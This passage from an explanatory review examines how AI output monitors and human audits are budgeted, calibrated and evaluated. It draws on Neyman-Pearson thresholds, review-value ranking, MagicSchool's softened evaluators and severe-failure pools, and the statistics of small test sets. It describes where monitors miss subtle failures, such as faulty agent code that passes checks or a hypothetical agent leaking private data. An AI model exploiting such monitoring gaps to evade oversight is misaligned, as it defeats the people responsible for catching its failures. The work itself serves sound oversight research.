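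Some developers set this exchange rate directly, which then determines the review workload. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes detectors for cyber misuse whose thresholds minimise a weighted average of error rates. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. With only those two weights, the best rule flags anything with a likelihood ratio above 10. In the example, this rule flags all the "very high" and "high" outputs, giving a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 2.4%.

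### One budget for monitors and audits

Monitors and audits are paid for from the same budget. Each rule for which monitors to run determines the spending on monitors, and the lemma gives the best way to spend the rest on audits. Hua and colleagues therefore search exhaustively over these rules, work out the best audits for each, and keep the protocol with the highest recall.

Extending the four-result example shows why a search is necessary. Suppose the monitor above costs almost nothing to run and an audit costs $10, so the budget is 14 cents per harmless output. A second monitor costs 20 cents a call. It flags 80% of the harmful outputs it checks and 10% of the harmless ones, regardless of the first monitor's result. Running it on every output would exceed the budget, so the developer has to choose which outputs it checks.

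| Outputs the second monitor reads | Its cost per harmless output | Harmless outputs the rest of the budget can audit | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cents | 1.40% | 55.0% |
| Very high | 0.08 cents | 1.39% | 54.9% |
| High | 0.4 cents | 1.36% | 66.5% |
| Medium | 3.5 cents | 1.05% | 49.7% |
| High and medium | 3.9 cents | 1.01% | 67.7% |

Using the second monitor on "high" outputs helps because reviewers could previously read only half of them, chosen at random. A flag raises an output's ratio from 15 to 120, and no flag lowers it to 3.3, so reviewers know which half to read. Using the second monitor on "very high" outputs doesn't help, because reviewers will read those whatever it returns.

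Using the second monitor on "medium" outputs alone makes the result worse. A flag raises their ratio only to 9.1, which still ranks below the "high" outputs at 15, and the "high" outputs already use up the budget. But once the second monitor has also sorted the "high" outputs, the flagged "medium" ones at 9.1 rank above the unflagged "high" ones at 3.3, and checking both groups gives the best result in the table. A developer therefore can't judge each call separately, because its value depends on the other calls.

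A common shortcut is to call a second monitor, which takes more compute, whenever the first monitor's score is inconclusive. The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does this with two thresholds on a probe's score. It passes anything at or below the lower threshold, flags anything at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases to send to a larger monitor. The smaller monitor may be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, or the larger one may be no more accurate. In one of their examples, a probe correctly gave a wrist-scan report a low score of 0.05. Routing by uncertainty sent the report to a much larger model, which wrongly scored it at almost 1.

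The method trains a second probe to predict how much the large model would improve on the first probe's score. When up to 35% of inputs could go to the large model, this raised AUROC by 4.0 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8 points over uncertainty-based routing. The advantage was at least as large when the large model was replaced by a small one that performed worse overall than the first probe. The method called this small model on only about 35% of inputs, although it was allowed to call it on 80%. The test sets were half high-stakes conversations and half ordinary ones, so the gains may differ in real monitoring, where base rates are low and thresholds are strict.

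### What the doubled recall depends on

In a code-review setting, Hua and colleagues more than doubled recall compared with a naive baseline. They attribute the gain to both the likelihood ratios and the trade-off between spending on monitors and spending on interventions. They also show that a combination of two monitors can do at least as well as either monitor alone at every budget, and better at some.

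The significance of a doubling depends on the baseline. In the four-result example, auditing at random has a recall of 1.4%, and the ratio order's recall is 39 times as high. Auditing from the highest score down has the same recall as the ratio order because the two orders are identical. For a single monitor whose higher scores always mean a greater chance of harm, the lemma does not improve on an ordinary threshold.

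The method is more useful when there are two monitors. Reviewers then have to decide, for instance, whether scores of 9 and 4 are more worrying than scores of 6 and 7, and the likelihood ratio puts every pair on one scale. The method can also help when a developer has been running an expensive monitor on the wrong cases. In the table above, switching from the worst calling rule to the best raises recall from 49.7% to 67.7% with the same two monitors and the same budget.

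### When the estimated probabilities are wrong

The protocol is optimal for the probabilities the developer enters, which are estimates. Errors in the harmless column affect the review workload. If "very high" results occur on 1.2% of harmless outputs instead of 0.4%, the plan requires auditing 2.2% of outputs instead of 1.4%. The reviewers can't keep up, and the team will notice this quickly.

Errors in the harmful column are harder to notice. Suppose the test cases were more blatant than real failures, and real harmful outputs receive the four results 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of the time. The ratios become 25, 10, 2.3 and 0.4. The order and the workload stay the same, and the plan is still the best use of the budget, but recall is 20% instead of 55%. The only visible sign is that reviewers find fewer harmful outputs, which could easily be mistaken for the AI producing fewer of them.

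The order itself can be wrong when there are many possible results and few harmful examples. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 8 to 3 of 20 harmful test outputs and 5 of 1,000 harmless ones, and a score of 9 to 2 of the harmful outputs and 6 of the harmless ones. The estimated ratios are 30 and 17, so the method would audit the 8s before the 9s. If one harmful output had scored 9 instead of 8, the estimates would be 20 and 25, and the order would reverse. Using pairs of scores from two monitors makes this worse, because the same few examples are spread over many more combinations. A developer can smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores, or require that a higher score never ranks below a lower one. Either remedy slightly lowers recall if the odd pattern was real.

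Even a correct ranking of cases needs a cut-off, and a cut-off that exactly meets the budget on a sample will often exceed it on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a cut-off for each that kept the false alarm rate in the sample at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of them. Choosing the cut-off by cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

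Their remedy is a stricter threshold with a known chance of failure. With 1,000 harmless outputs and a limit of 1.4%, the obvious threshold flags 14 of them. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, a developer should choose a threshold that flags only seven. That is expensive, as halving the budget to 0.7% in the four-result example cuts recall from 55% to 44.5%. There is also a minimum sample size:

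n ≥ log(accepted chance of failure) / log(1 − false alarm limit)

For 95% confidence, the minimum sample is 59 harmless outputs if the limit is 5%, and 1,497 if it is 0.2%. With a sample of the minimum size, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample.

Pona and colleagues measured the same problem in their cascade. They set a target of at least 80% accuracy and compared two ways of choosing the threshold on 500 random splits of the data. When they chose a threshold that met the target on the calibration data, it missed the target on new data in 43.6% of trials. Adding a statistical test reduced this to 5.6%. But no threshold passed the test in about a third of trials, and in the rest the cascade called the large model on 45% of inputs on average, compared with 21% without the test.

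### Ranking by what a review can change

For Hua and colleagues, a harmful output that gets an audit is a success, and every success counts the same. Park and colleagues, who work at the Seoul company Tynapse, drop both assumptions. Their subject is wrong answers from assistants that answer questions about documents, where an answer that nobody reviews goes to the user as it is. They score each answer by

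review value = (risk × actionability × impact) / review cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Actionability ("intervention affordance" in the paper) runs from 0 to 1 and is the product of two components: whether the available evidence makes clear what needs correcting, and whether there is one clear way to correct it. Impact is how much the error matters.

For example, an answer might have a 90% chance of overstating the scope of a finding. Park and colleagues give this kind of error an actionability of 0.09 and an impact of 2, so the answer's review value is 0.16 at a cost of 1. Another answer has a 50% chance of containing a wrong number that a reviewer could correct from a table. This error has an actionability of 1 and an impact of 1, so the answer's review value is 0.5. The answer with the possible scope error therefore ranks first by risk but second by review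 value.

They compare rankings on two measures. The Wrong-Answer Exposure Ratio (WAER) is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews, which is the miss rate for a fixed number of reviews. Post-repair residual exposure (PRRE) also counts wrong answers that a reviewer reads but cannot repair:

PRRE = 1 − (repairable wrong answers reviewed / all wrong answers)

Lower is better for both. Fixed rules determine what is repairable. For instance, a wrong number is repairable if the evidence contains the right one, but a wrong conclusion never is.

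The benchmark has 720 answers based on two public datasets, one of questions about financial reports and one of scientific claims. Half are wrong, and half are correct and written in a matching style. The researchers introduced five types of error and assigned the actionability and impact of each type by hand. The last column below shows the share of answers that reviewers would read in one run of the review-value ranking, with a budget of 20% of all answers.

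| Error type | Wrong answers | Actionability | Impact | Actionability × impact | Repairable | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 60 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 60 | 93% |
| Reversed direction | 60 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 60 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 32 | 22% |
| Wrong conclusion | 120 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 38% |
| Overstated scope | 60 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0% |

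### A near tie on one measure and a gap on the other

At a 20% budget, reviewers read 144 answers. The risk ranking leaves 60.5% of wrong answers unreviewed, and the review-value ranking leaves 60.0%. The rankings differ much more on PRRE, at 88.1% for the risk ranking and 71.6% for the review-value ranking.

The two rankings nearly tie on WAER because both fill almost the whole review queue with wrong answers, about 142 of 144 for the risk ranking and all 144 for review value. With 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, even a perfect ranking leaves 216 wrong answers, or 60%, unread.

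PRRE differs between the two queues because they contain different errors. About 43 of the answers in the risk queue are repairable, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue. If reviewers read 144 wrong answers picked at random, about 64 would be repairable. The risk score therefore selected fewer repairable errors than random selection would, which accounts for 21 of the 59 extra repairs in the review-value queue. Review value selected more than random selection would, which accounts for the other 38.

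The gap was smaller when Park and colleagues used the risk score from a stronger checker. Ranking by that score alone gave a PRRE of 76.7%, or about 84 repairs. Multiplying it by actionability and impact lowered PRRE to 66.7%, or 120 repairs. Multiplying it by actionability alone lowered PRRE to 60%, and each of the 144 reviews led to a repair. Including impact raised PRRE because the benchmark's rules treat the errors with the greatest impact as beyond repair.

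The near tie on WAER persists when the base rate of wrong answers falls to 5%, but not when it falls to 30%. At 5%, a 20% budget allows four times as many reviews as there are wrong answers, and both rankings miss about 15.5% of the wrong answers. The gap on PRRE is about half as large as at the original base rate, with 63.2% for risk and 55.1% for review value. At 30%, review value is ahead on both measures, with a WAER of 33.1% against 40.1% for risk. Safety monitoring has far lower base rates, and the main difficulty there is getting the harmful outputs into the queue at all.

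### How far the result rests on the benchmark's assumptions

The ranking uses hand-set actionability values, and PRRE uses separate repair rules, but both depend on the type of error. Wrong numbers have the highest actionability and are always repairable, while overstated scope has the lowest and is never repairable. A ranking that prefers high actionability is therefore very likely to do well on PRRE. Park and colleagues acknowledge this link and present the benchmark as a way to separate the two goals. They don't claim that it measures what human reviewers would achieve.

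They also tested what happens when the hand-set values are wrong, by adding the same amount to both components of actionability for every error type. The table shows their PRRE results and the resulting products of actionability and impact, with each component capped at 1.

| Shift in both components | Wrong number | Reversed direction | Unsupported addition | Wrong conclusion | Overstated scope | PRRE, review value | PRRE, risk only |
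|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 60.4% | 88.1% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| +0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 0.50 | 88.8% | 88.1% |

With a shift of +0.2, review value does slightly worse than risk alone. This is because a wrong conclusion has an impact of 3, so even a modest rise in its actionability lifts its product above that of a wrong number, and the queue fills with errors that the rules treat as unfixable. Random changes matter less than a uniform shift. When the researchers varied the components at random by up to 0.1, review value did better every time, and with variations of up to 0.3 it still did better 84% of the time.

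The repair rules are also open to question. In a separate pilot with 100 answers, repairs succeeded on 73% of wrong conclusions, a type the main benchmark counts as never repairable. At that rate, the 45 wrong conclusions in the review-value queue in the table of error types would add about 33 repairs. The risk queue could gain about 14 to 72, depending on how many of its unrepairable errors were wrong conclusions. The difference between the queues, now 59 repairs, could be anywhere from about 20 to 78.

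A more serious problem for safety monitoring is that, when wrong answers are weighted by their impact, the review-value ranking leaves 66.8% of the total unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for the risk ranking. Park and colleagues regard this as an intended trade-off, since severe errors that nobody can repair are a poor use of a reviewer's time. That may be sensible for answers about financial tables, but if an AI agent has leaked private data, being unable to repair the harm would be a poor reason to leave the transcript unread.

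Actionability is hard to score because it depends on what counts as changing the outcome. PRRE gives credit only for corrections, not for withholding an answer or passing it to someone else. A person who audits an agent's action before it takes effect can stop it, whatever harm it would do. Actionability is then close to 1 for everything, and review value reduces to risk times impact divided by cost. A person who reads the transcript the next day can't undo a leak, but may be able to suspend the agent and prevent the next one. If actionability covers only the harm already done, irreversible failures rank last in the review queue.

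### What a deployer has to estimate

To use the method of Hua and colleagues, a developer needs to know how likely each monitor result is on harmless outputs and on harmful ones. Ordinary traffic provides plenty of harmless outputs, but harmful ones usually have to come from constructed test cases.

Statisticians have methods for transferring such estimates to a new setting, but these need information that a monitoring team may not have. Qiu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*, studied medical screening rules derived from one population and applied to another. A rule's false alarm rate can exceed its intended limit if the mix of patients changes, or if the same test results come to indicate a different risk. Their correction needs an unlabelled sample from the new population and the prevalence of the disease in it. A monitoring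 team has plenty of unlabelled traffic, but prevalence corresponds to the base rate of harm, which the team is trying to find out. The correction also assumes that the two populations differ only in limited ways, and the team would need labelled cases from the new population to check this.

To estimate the value of a review, a developer has to estimate not only the risk but also the impact of each failure, the time the review takes, and how much it would change. How much it would change depends on the decision at stake. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing the person's opinion. The value is therefore zero if no opinion the person might give would change the choice, however well informed the person is.

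Suppose that letting a harmful action through is five times as bad as halting a harmless one. Halting is then the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in six. A monitor estimates the chance at 10%, so the action would go ahead without a review. If a reviewer could only lower the estimate to 2% or raise it to 15%, the review would have no value, because the action would go ahead in either case. The review would be worth doing if it could raise the estimate to 30%, since halting would then be the better choice.

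Shah and colleagues tested this with five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays. They correlated how much each reader improved on the model's predictions with how much the reader improved the resulting decisions. The average correlation was 0.48 when misses and false alarms were weighted equally, but −0.05 when misses were weighted five times as heavily, with the same readers, model and images. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as misses, an average of 97% of the cases where reader and model disagreed most had no estimated decision value. A developer who changes the weight given to halting an agent may therefore need to reassess which cases are worth reviewing.

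The value of review also depends on how well reviewers recognise failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily identified faults that caused a visible failure. When the code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault but remained highly confident, sometimes because they ran only generic checks and sometimes because they misread evidence of the defect. The subtle failures that are hardest for a monitor to detect may also be the hardest for reviewers to recognise. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the harmful outputs they review, the 55% recall in the four-result example falls to 33%.

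Evidence from outside AI suggests that ranking by benefit is worthwhile only with good data. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) uses five randomised trials, of interventions ranging from grants for poor households to smaller school classes, to compare helping the people at greatest risk with helping those who would benefit most. Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate estimates of benefit by giving the model some advance information about outcomes. With these estimates, targeting by benefit did substantially better, even when the estimates were somewhat biased. But the data from most of the trials weren't enough to estimate who would benefit.

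A team that follows the Neyman-Pearson rule is already running a small randomised trial. In the four-result example, reviewers read a random half of the "high" outputs. Comparing outcomes between the read and unread halves would show how much a review changes. But each half contains about three harmful outputs a day, so it could take months to learn anything about one particular kind of failure.

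## A school software company's evaluators and its separate test for severe failures

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners, writing feedback and chatbots for students, and millions of teachers use them. The company checks the tools' responses with language-model monitors that it calls evaluators. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company made 21 of these evaluators flag far fewer responses, and how it used a separate set of severe failures to check that they had not become too lenient.

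Each evaluator looks for one kind of failure and returns pass or fail with a short explanation. Four are grouped as "critical" and cover mishandled student distress, emotional attachment to a chatbot, discrimination and factual errors. The others cover tone, teaching quality and technical faults such as cut-off responses. All are reviewing monitors, so their flags go to an analyst, who may recommend a change to the product. A separate moderation system alerts teachers in real time.

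### How false alarms filled the queue

Over six months, the company's evaluators made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged about 140,000 of them, or roughly 770 a day. The team had a second language model re-examine every flag, and it did not confirm 94% of them. An unconfirmed flag isn't necessarily a false alarm, but analysts could not rely on the queue of flags. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time establishing that the product itself had not got worse.

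Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that even a 1% false alarm rate overwhelms analysts when real failures are rare. If one in 10,000 evaluations involves a real failure, 2.5 million evaluations would include 250 real failures and produce about 25,000 false alarms. Running many evaluators makes this worse. If 21 evaluators check the same harmless response, each with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, there is a 19% chance that at least one will flag it.

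The team tested the original evaluators on a benchmark of 2,482 invented edge cases, using ordinary responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators raised 4,002 flags and flagged 84% of the cases at least once. On review, the team judged only 24 of the flags correct.

### Softer prompts and unanimous panels

The team rewrote most of the prompts by hand, making three kinds of edit. For ten evaluators, it added a rule to pass any case in which the violation is a judgement call. For six, it allowed a fail only when the failure dominated the response. For eleven, it replaced checklists, in which any one item could trigger a fail, with a judgement of the whole response. The team did not add the second rule to any of the four critical evaluators. That seems right, since a chatbot that ignores one mention of self-harm has failed badly even if the rest of its answer is good.

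Before the edits, for example, three phrases of excessive praise in a short passage were enough to fail the sycophancy check, so the evaluator flagged warm feedback that praised a student's work and then corrected specific mistakes. The new prompt requires at least five such phrases, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching. If the judge has to search sentence by sentence to find five, it must pass the response.

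Sixteen of the evaluators also use a panel, in which the same model judges the same case up to five times with the same prompt. The evaluator flags the case only if every run returns a fail. The runs happen one after another and stop at the first pass, which keeps the cost low. If each run independently fails a case with probability p, a panel of k runs needs on average

1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1)

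calls. At the original average flag rate of 7.7%, a panel of five needs about 1.08 calls per case. Rohlfs and colleagues found that the amount of text an evaluator has to read affected the cost more than the size of the panel did.

If a panel's three runs were independent and each had a 1% false alarm rate, all three would fail a harmless case only about once in a million. The measured effect was much smaller. When the team moved three critical evaluators from one run to three without changing the prompts, their flags on the benchmark fell by about 40% on average. A model that misjudges a case once tends to misjudge it again, so a panel removes only the flags that the model raises inconsistently. The team's records suggest that prompt changes accounted for most of the overall reduction in flags. For instance, the readability evaluator went from flagging 11.28% of the benchmark to flagging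 none of it, using only a single run.

Requiring unanimity can also miss real failures. If each run has a 90% chance of failing a bad response, five independent runs will all fail it only 59% of the time. Repeated verdicts from one model are far from independent, so the rule probably misses fewer failures than this suggests. The company keeps responses with split verdicts in a lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the rule would be wrong for a system that moderates content in real time.

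### A pool of failures that the evaluators must still catch

A team that tried only to reduce flags would end up with a monitor that never flags anything. MagicSchool therefore built a second test set of 570 invented "egregious" failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. People reviewed every case and kept only unambiguous examples of the failure. In one case, a student's essay mentions thoughts of self-harm and the AI comments only on the writing.

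The company deployed a critical evaluator only if it caught every case in its pool. Other evaluators could miss a few cases, but the team rejected sharp drops in the number caught. Among the configurations that passed, it preferred the one with the fewest flags on the benchmark. The requirement led the team to discard one draft of the student-safety prompt, which had passed a response that answered a distressed student's academic question but ignored the distress.

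| Evaluator | Benchmark cases flagged | Egregious cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Student safety | 1.41% → 0.24% | 100% → 100% |
| Emotional attachment | 0.77% → 0.12% | 96% → 100% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.93% → 0.04% | 100% → 100% |
| Readability | 11.28% → 0.00% | 100% → 100% |
| Shallow answers | 54.71% → 0.12% | 96.5% → 100% |
| AI-style writing | 43.71% → 0.04% | 100% → 100% |
| Mathematical errors | 0.32% → 0.40% | 73.3% → 100% |
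| Incomplete answers | 3.51% → 0.81% | 93.3% → 100% |

Across all 21 evaluators, the median share of benchmark cases flagged fell from 1.9% to 0.04%. Every evaluator now catches all the egregious cases in its pool, including eight that missed some before. The team changed some of the judge models and made nine prompts stricter about the failures it cared about most, as well as softening prompts, which alone would not explain that improvement. The evaluator for mathematical errors improved most on the egregious cases, and it now flags slightly more of the benchmark than before.

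On the benchmark, the new configurations raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. False alarms fell from 3,978 to 45, and precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The team checked all 88 new flags by hand but used fixed rules as well as human review for the 4,002 earlier ones. This difference in method could hardly explain such a large gap.

The precision figure is less impressive for the failures that matter most. Thirty of the 43 correct flags were for truncated or malformed responses, which are fairly easy to recognise. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, and only 13 of those were correct, or 22%. All 20 flags for incomplete answers were false alarms. (A table caption in the paper counts these 20 as real failures, but that would bring the total to at least 50, more than the 43 reported.)

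The results also leave out five evaluators that check whether a response followed its instructions. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the benchmark, so the company did not deploy them in this round. The flag rates on new material could be higher, because the team tuned its prompts on the same benchmark it used to report results.

### Coverage, weighted recall and the worst category

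MagicSchool's measure is close to critical-failure coverage, the share of the gravest failures in a test set that a monitor flags. The monitor has to run exactly as it does in practice, with the same prompt, model, threshold and panel rule. However, MagicSchool's pools include cases that are egregious but not critical. For example, a response full of AI-style phrases may be an unmistakable violation, but missing it would not endanger anyone. Only the pools for the critical evaluators measure critical-failure coverage in the stricter sense, and even those include some factual errors that would do little harm.

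Two other measures also take account of severity:

severity-weighted recall = summed weights of the failures caught / summed weights of all failures

worst-category recall = the lowest recall in any one category

Suppose a test set has 95 minor failures and five severe ones. Monitor A catches all the minor failures but none of the severe ones, while monitor B catches 85 minor failures and all five severe ones. The table adds monitor C, which misses one severe failure, and monitor D, which catches only severe failures. The table treats minor and severe failures as the two categories.

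| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failures caught, of 95 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 0 |
| Severe failures caught, of 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ordinary recall | 95% | 90% | 99% | 5% |
| Critical-failure coverage | 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Weighted recall, severe counts 10 times | 66% | 93% | 93% | 34% |
| Weighted recall, severe counts 100 times | 16% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| Worst-category recall | 0% | 89% | 80% | 0% |

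A has higher ordinary recall than B, even though A misses every critical failure. If each critical failure has a weight of 100, the total weight is 95 + 500 = 595, so A scores 95/595, or 16%, and B scores 585/595, or 98%. Critical-failure coverage also ranks B above A, but it gives B and D the same score because it ignores minor failures.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports a similar result with real monitors. Ghafouri inserted single errors into correct records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. Six language models judged the 416 faulty records, 12 of which had errors in the gravest class. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, caught 78% of all the errors but missed four of the gravest 12, all of them tenfold overdoses. The general-purpose gpt-oss 20B caught 71% of all the errors, including all 12 of the gravest.

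Like ordinary recall, all these measures ignore false alarms, so they can be misleading. For example, when Ghafouri's judges were given the agents' actions but not the data that came back from the patient files, they missed none of the 12 gravest errors but flagged around 40% of the correct records. When they were also given the data and the agents' reasoning, they missed 6% of the gravest errors on average and flagged 6% of the correct records. Coverage is therefore informative only alongside a false alarm rate, or at least a flag rate like the one MagicSchool reports.

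Worst-category recall is useful for finding gaps that an average hides. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested monitors on 11 categories of harmful request. GPT-4 caught 86.8% overall but only 30% of the requests for expert advice. But a low-stakes category, or one with doubtful labels, can decide the ranking, as the expert advice category shows. The commercial monitor Lakera had the highest worst-category recall, at 43%, even though it caught only 63% of the requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and GPT-4 caught all of them.

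When each category has few cases, the worst one also tends to look worse than it is. Mariaccia and colleagues had about 30 cases per category. With that many, a monitor with a true recall of 90% in all 11 categories would, on average, appear to catch only 81% in its worst one by chance. The newer version of the benchmark, described in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), has 100 cases per category, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

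A monitor that grades severity can flag a severe case but grade it as mild, and reviewers who start with the highest grade may never reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) therefore counts a malicious item as caught only if the judge calls it malicious, and a merely suspicious item as caught if the judge calls it either suspicious or malicious. The items were descriptions that AI agents publish about themselves for other agents to read. On 260 harmful items, recall ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across models given the same prompt. GPT-5.5 had the 92.3% recall but assigned the exact grade in only 77.3% of cases, and the 15-point difference consists of suspicious items that it graded as malicious. The test included no harmless items, so the results can't show how much of the high recall comes from a general tendency to flag.

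Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how often judge models underrate severe cases. They took the cases that GPT-5 had graded critical or high and counted how many a smaller model graded low or pass. A 4-billion-parameter judge gave these lower grades to 44% of the cases, compared with about 10% for judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters. When GPT-5 graded the cases again, it gave low or pass to 4%. There were no human labels, so these are disagreements with GPT-5's original grades and not necessarily mistakes.

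### Who sets the weights

In the example, B beats A at any weight above 2, so almost anyone who thinks severity matters at all would prefer B. Choosing between B and C is harder because C catches ten minor failures that B misses but misses one severe failure that B catches. B is better only if one severe failure counts for more than ten minor ones.

One published set of weights would make B and C tie. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants, gives threats to life a weight of 10 and minor inconvenience a weight of 1. It gives financial loss or fraud a weight of only 5, so if the five grave cases counted as fraud instead of threats to life, C would win 96% to 92%. The result therefore depends as much on how the cases are graded as on how the weights are set.

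Both kinds of decision can be poorly supported. *Almost Human* assigns most of its weights by rule and sets the weights for 18 items by hand. Ghafouri graded errors by fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed.

A company selling monitor C would have a reason to prefer a weight below 10, and a company selling B would have a reason to prefer one above it. It helps to fix the grades and weights before anyone sees the results, and to let the people accountable for the harm set them. A report can also state the weight at which the ranking changes, so readers who disagree about whether a severe failure is 20 or 200 times as bad as a minor one can see that they still agree on B.

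Very high weights can also produce odd rankings. At a weight of 100, D narrowly beats C, although C catches 99 of the 100 failures and D catches five. Whatever the weight, enough minor catches can make up for a severe miss. If missing even one critical failure is unacceptable, it is better to consider only monitors that catch every critical failure, then use weighted recall to choose among them. MagicSchool's procedure for its critical evaluators is similar, but the second step uses the number of flags instead of weighted recall. Another option is to report results at several levels of severity instead of using weights, as *FlexGuard* (2026) does with three standards of strictness for content moderation. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scores medical advice from AI models with weights that rise with severity, but separately reports how many cases contained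 a potentially severe error.

### What no misses in a small pool can show

A monitor can have a substantial miss rate and still catch every case in a small pool. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Cases, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
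|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 79 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

MagicSchool's smallest pool has 12 cases, and its largest, for student safety, has 79. Rohlfs and colleagues report that the true capture rate could be as low as 73.5% for the smallest pool and 95.4% for the largest. These figures are slightly lower than the table implies because they come from two-sided intervals.

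Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic for tests in which a model produces no harmful output, and adds a way to measure how much such a result should change anyone's mind. A monitor with a 5% miss rate is about 26 times as likely to miss nothing in 60 cases as one with a 10% miss rate, so a clean result is strong evidence for the better monitor. But a monitor with a 1% miss rate is only 1.8 times as likely to get that result as one with a 2% miss rate. A clean result on 60 cases can therefore rule out a poor monitor, but it is weak evidence that a good one is good enough.

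Some common ways of calculating confidence intervals hide this uncertainty. Ghafouri reports an interval of 0% to 0% for the five judges that missed none of the 12 gravest errors. The interval comes from drawing repeated samples from the test results, and results with no misses can only produce samples with no misses. The exact upper limit is 22%. The usual interval based on the normal distribution also has zero width when every answer is right, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it on small tests. Even the contrast between MedGemma and gpt-oss 20B is weaker than it looks. If the two judges were equally likely to miss a grave error, and four errors were each missed by only one of them, the same judge would miss all four one time in eight.

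Near-duplicates weaken the evidence further. Nine of Ghafouri's 12 gravest errors are wrong doses, and a judge that recognises one will probably recognise most of the others. Kaur describes a standard correction:

effective number of cases = number of cases / (1 + (family size − 1) × correlation)

Suppose the 60 cases are six scenarios with ten variants each. With a correlation of 0.1 between variants, they are equivalent to about 32 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 4.9% to about 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 24%. If every variant of a scenario gets the same verdict, there are only six independent results and the limit is 39%. Kaur notes that the calculation is approximate and recommends modeling the clustering directly when it is strong.

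Counting steps instead of incidents causes the same problem. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examines a dataset in which 72 harmful interactions supply about 525 rows. A monitor that caught every row would seem to have a miss rate of at most 0.6%, but counting interactions raises that limit to about 4%. One real monitor's F1 score fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when every interaction counted equally.

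All these limits also assume that nobody used the pool to choose the monitor. A team that tries many prompts and keeps one that misses nothing may have found a lucky one. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of candidate prompts. With 20 prompts, the upper limit for a prompt with no misses rises from 4.9% to 9.5% on 60 cases, and from 3.7% to 7.3% on 79 cases.

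The simple correction works only if the prompts existed before the team saw any results from the pool. MagicSchool's team looked at individual failures and revised its prompts as it went, so the published intervals understate the uncertainty about its evaluators. The critical evaluators had to score perfectly before they could be deployed, so the final table could only show perfect scores for them.

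### Known failures and obvious failures

The main objection to a severe pool is that it contains only failures somebody thought of. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the test resembles use. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that their pools could miss a new kind of failure, and they rely on user feedback to find it.

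Their pools also consist of obvious examples. People removed the borderline cases, and for most of the evaluators a case stayed in only if several language models agreed that it was a failure. This favours failures that language models recognise easily, which makes a perfect score less surprising. The student-safety and diversity pools avoid part of this problem because people wrote or assembled the failing responses and did not filter them by model agreement.

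Softening a prompt is most likely to make an evaluator miss failures that are real but not blatant, and a pool of blatant cases can't reveal those misses. Correct flags on the benchmark rose from 24 to 43, which is mildly reassuring, but most of those flags concern broken output rather than harm to students.

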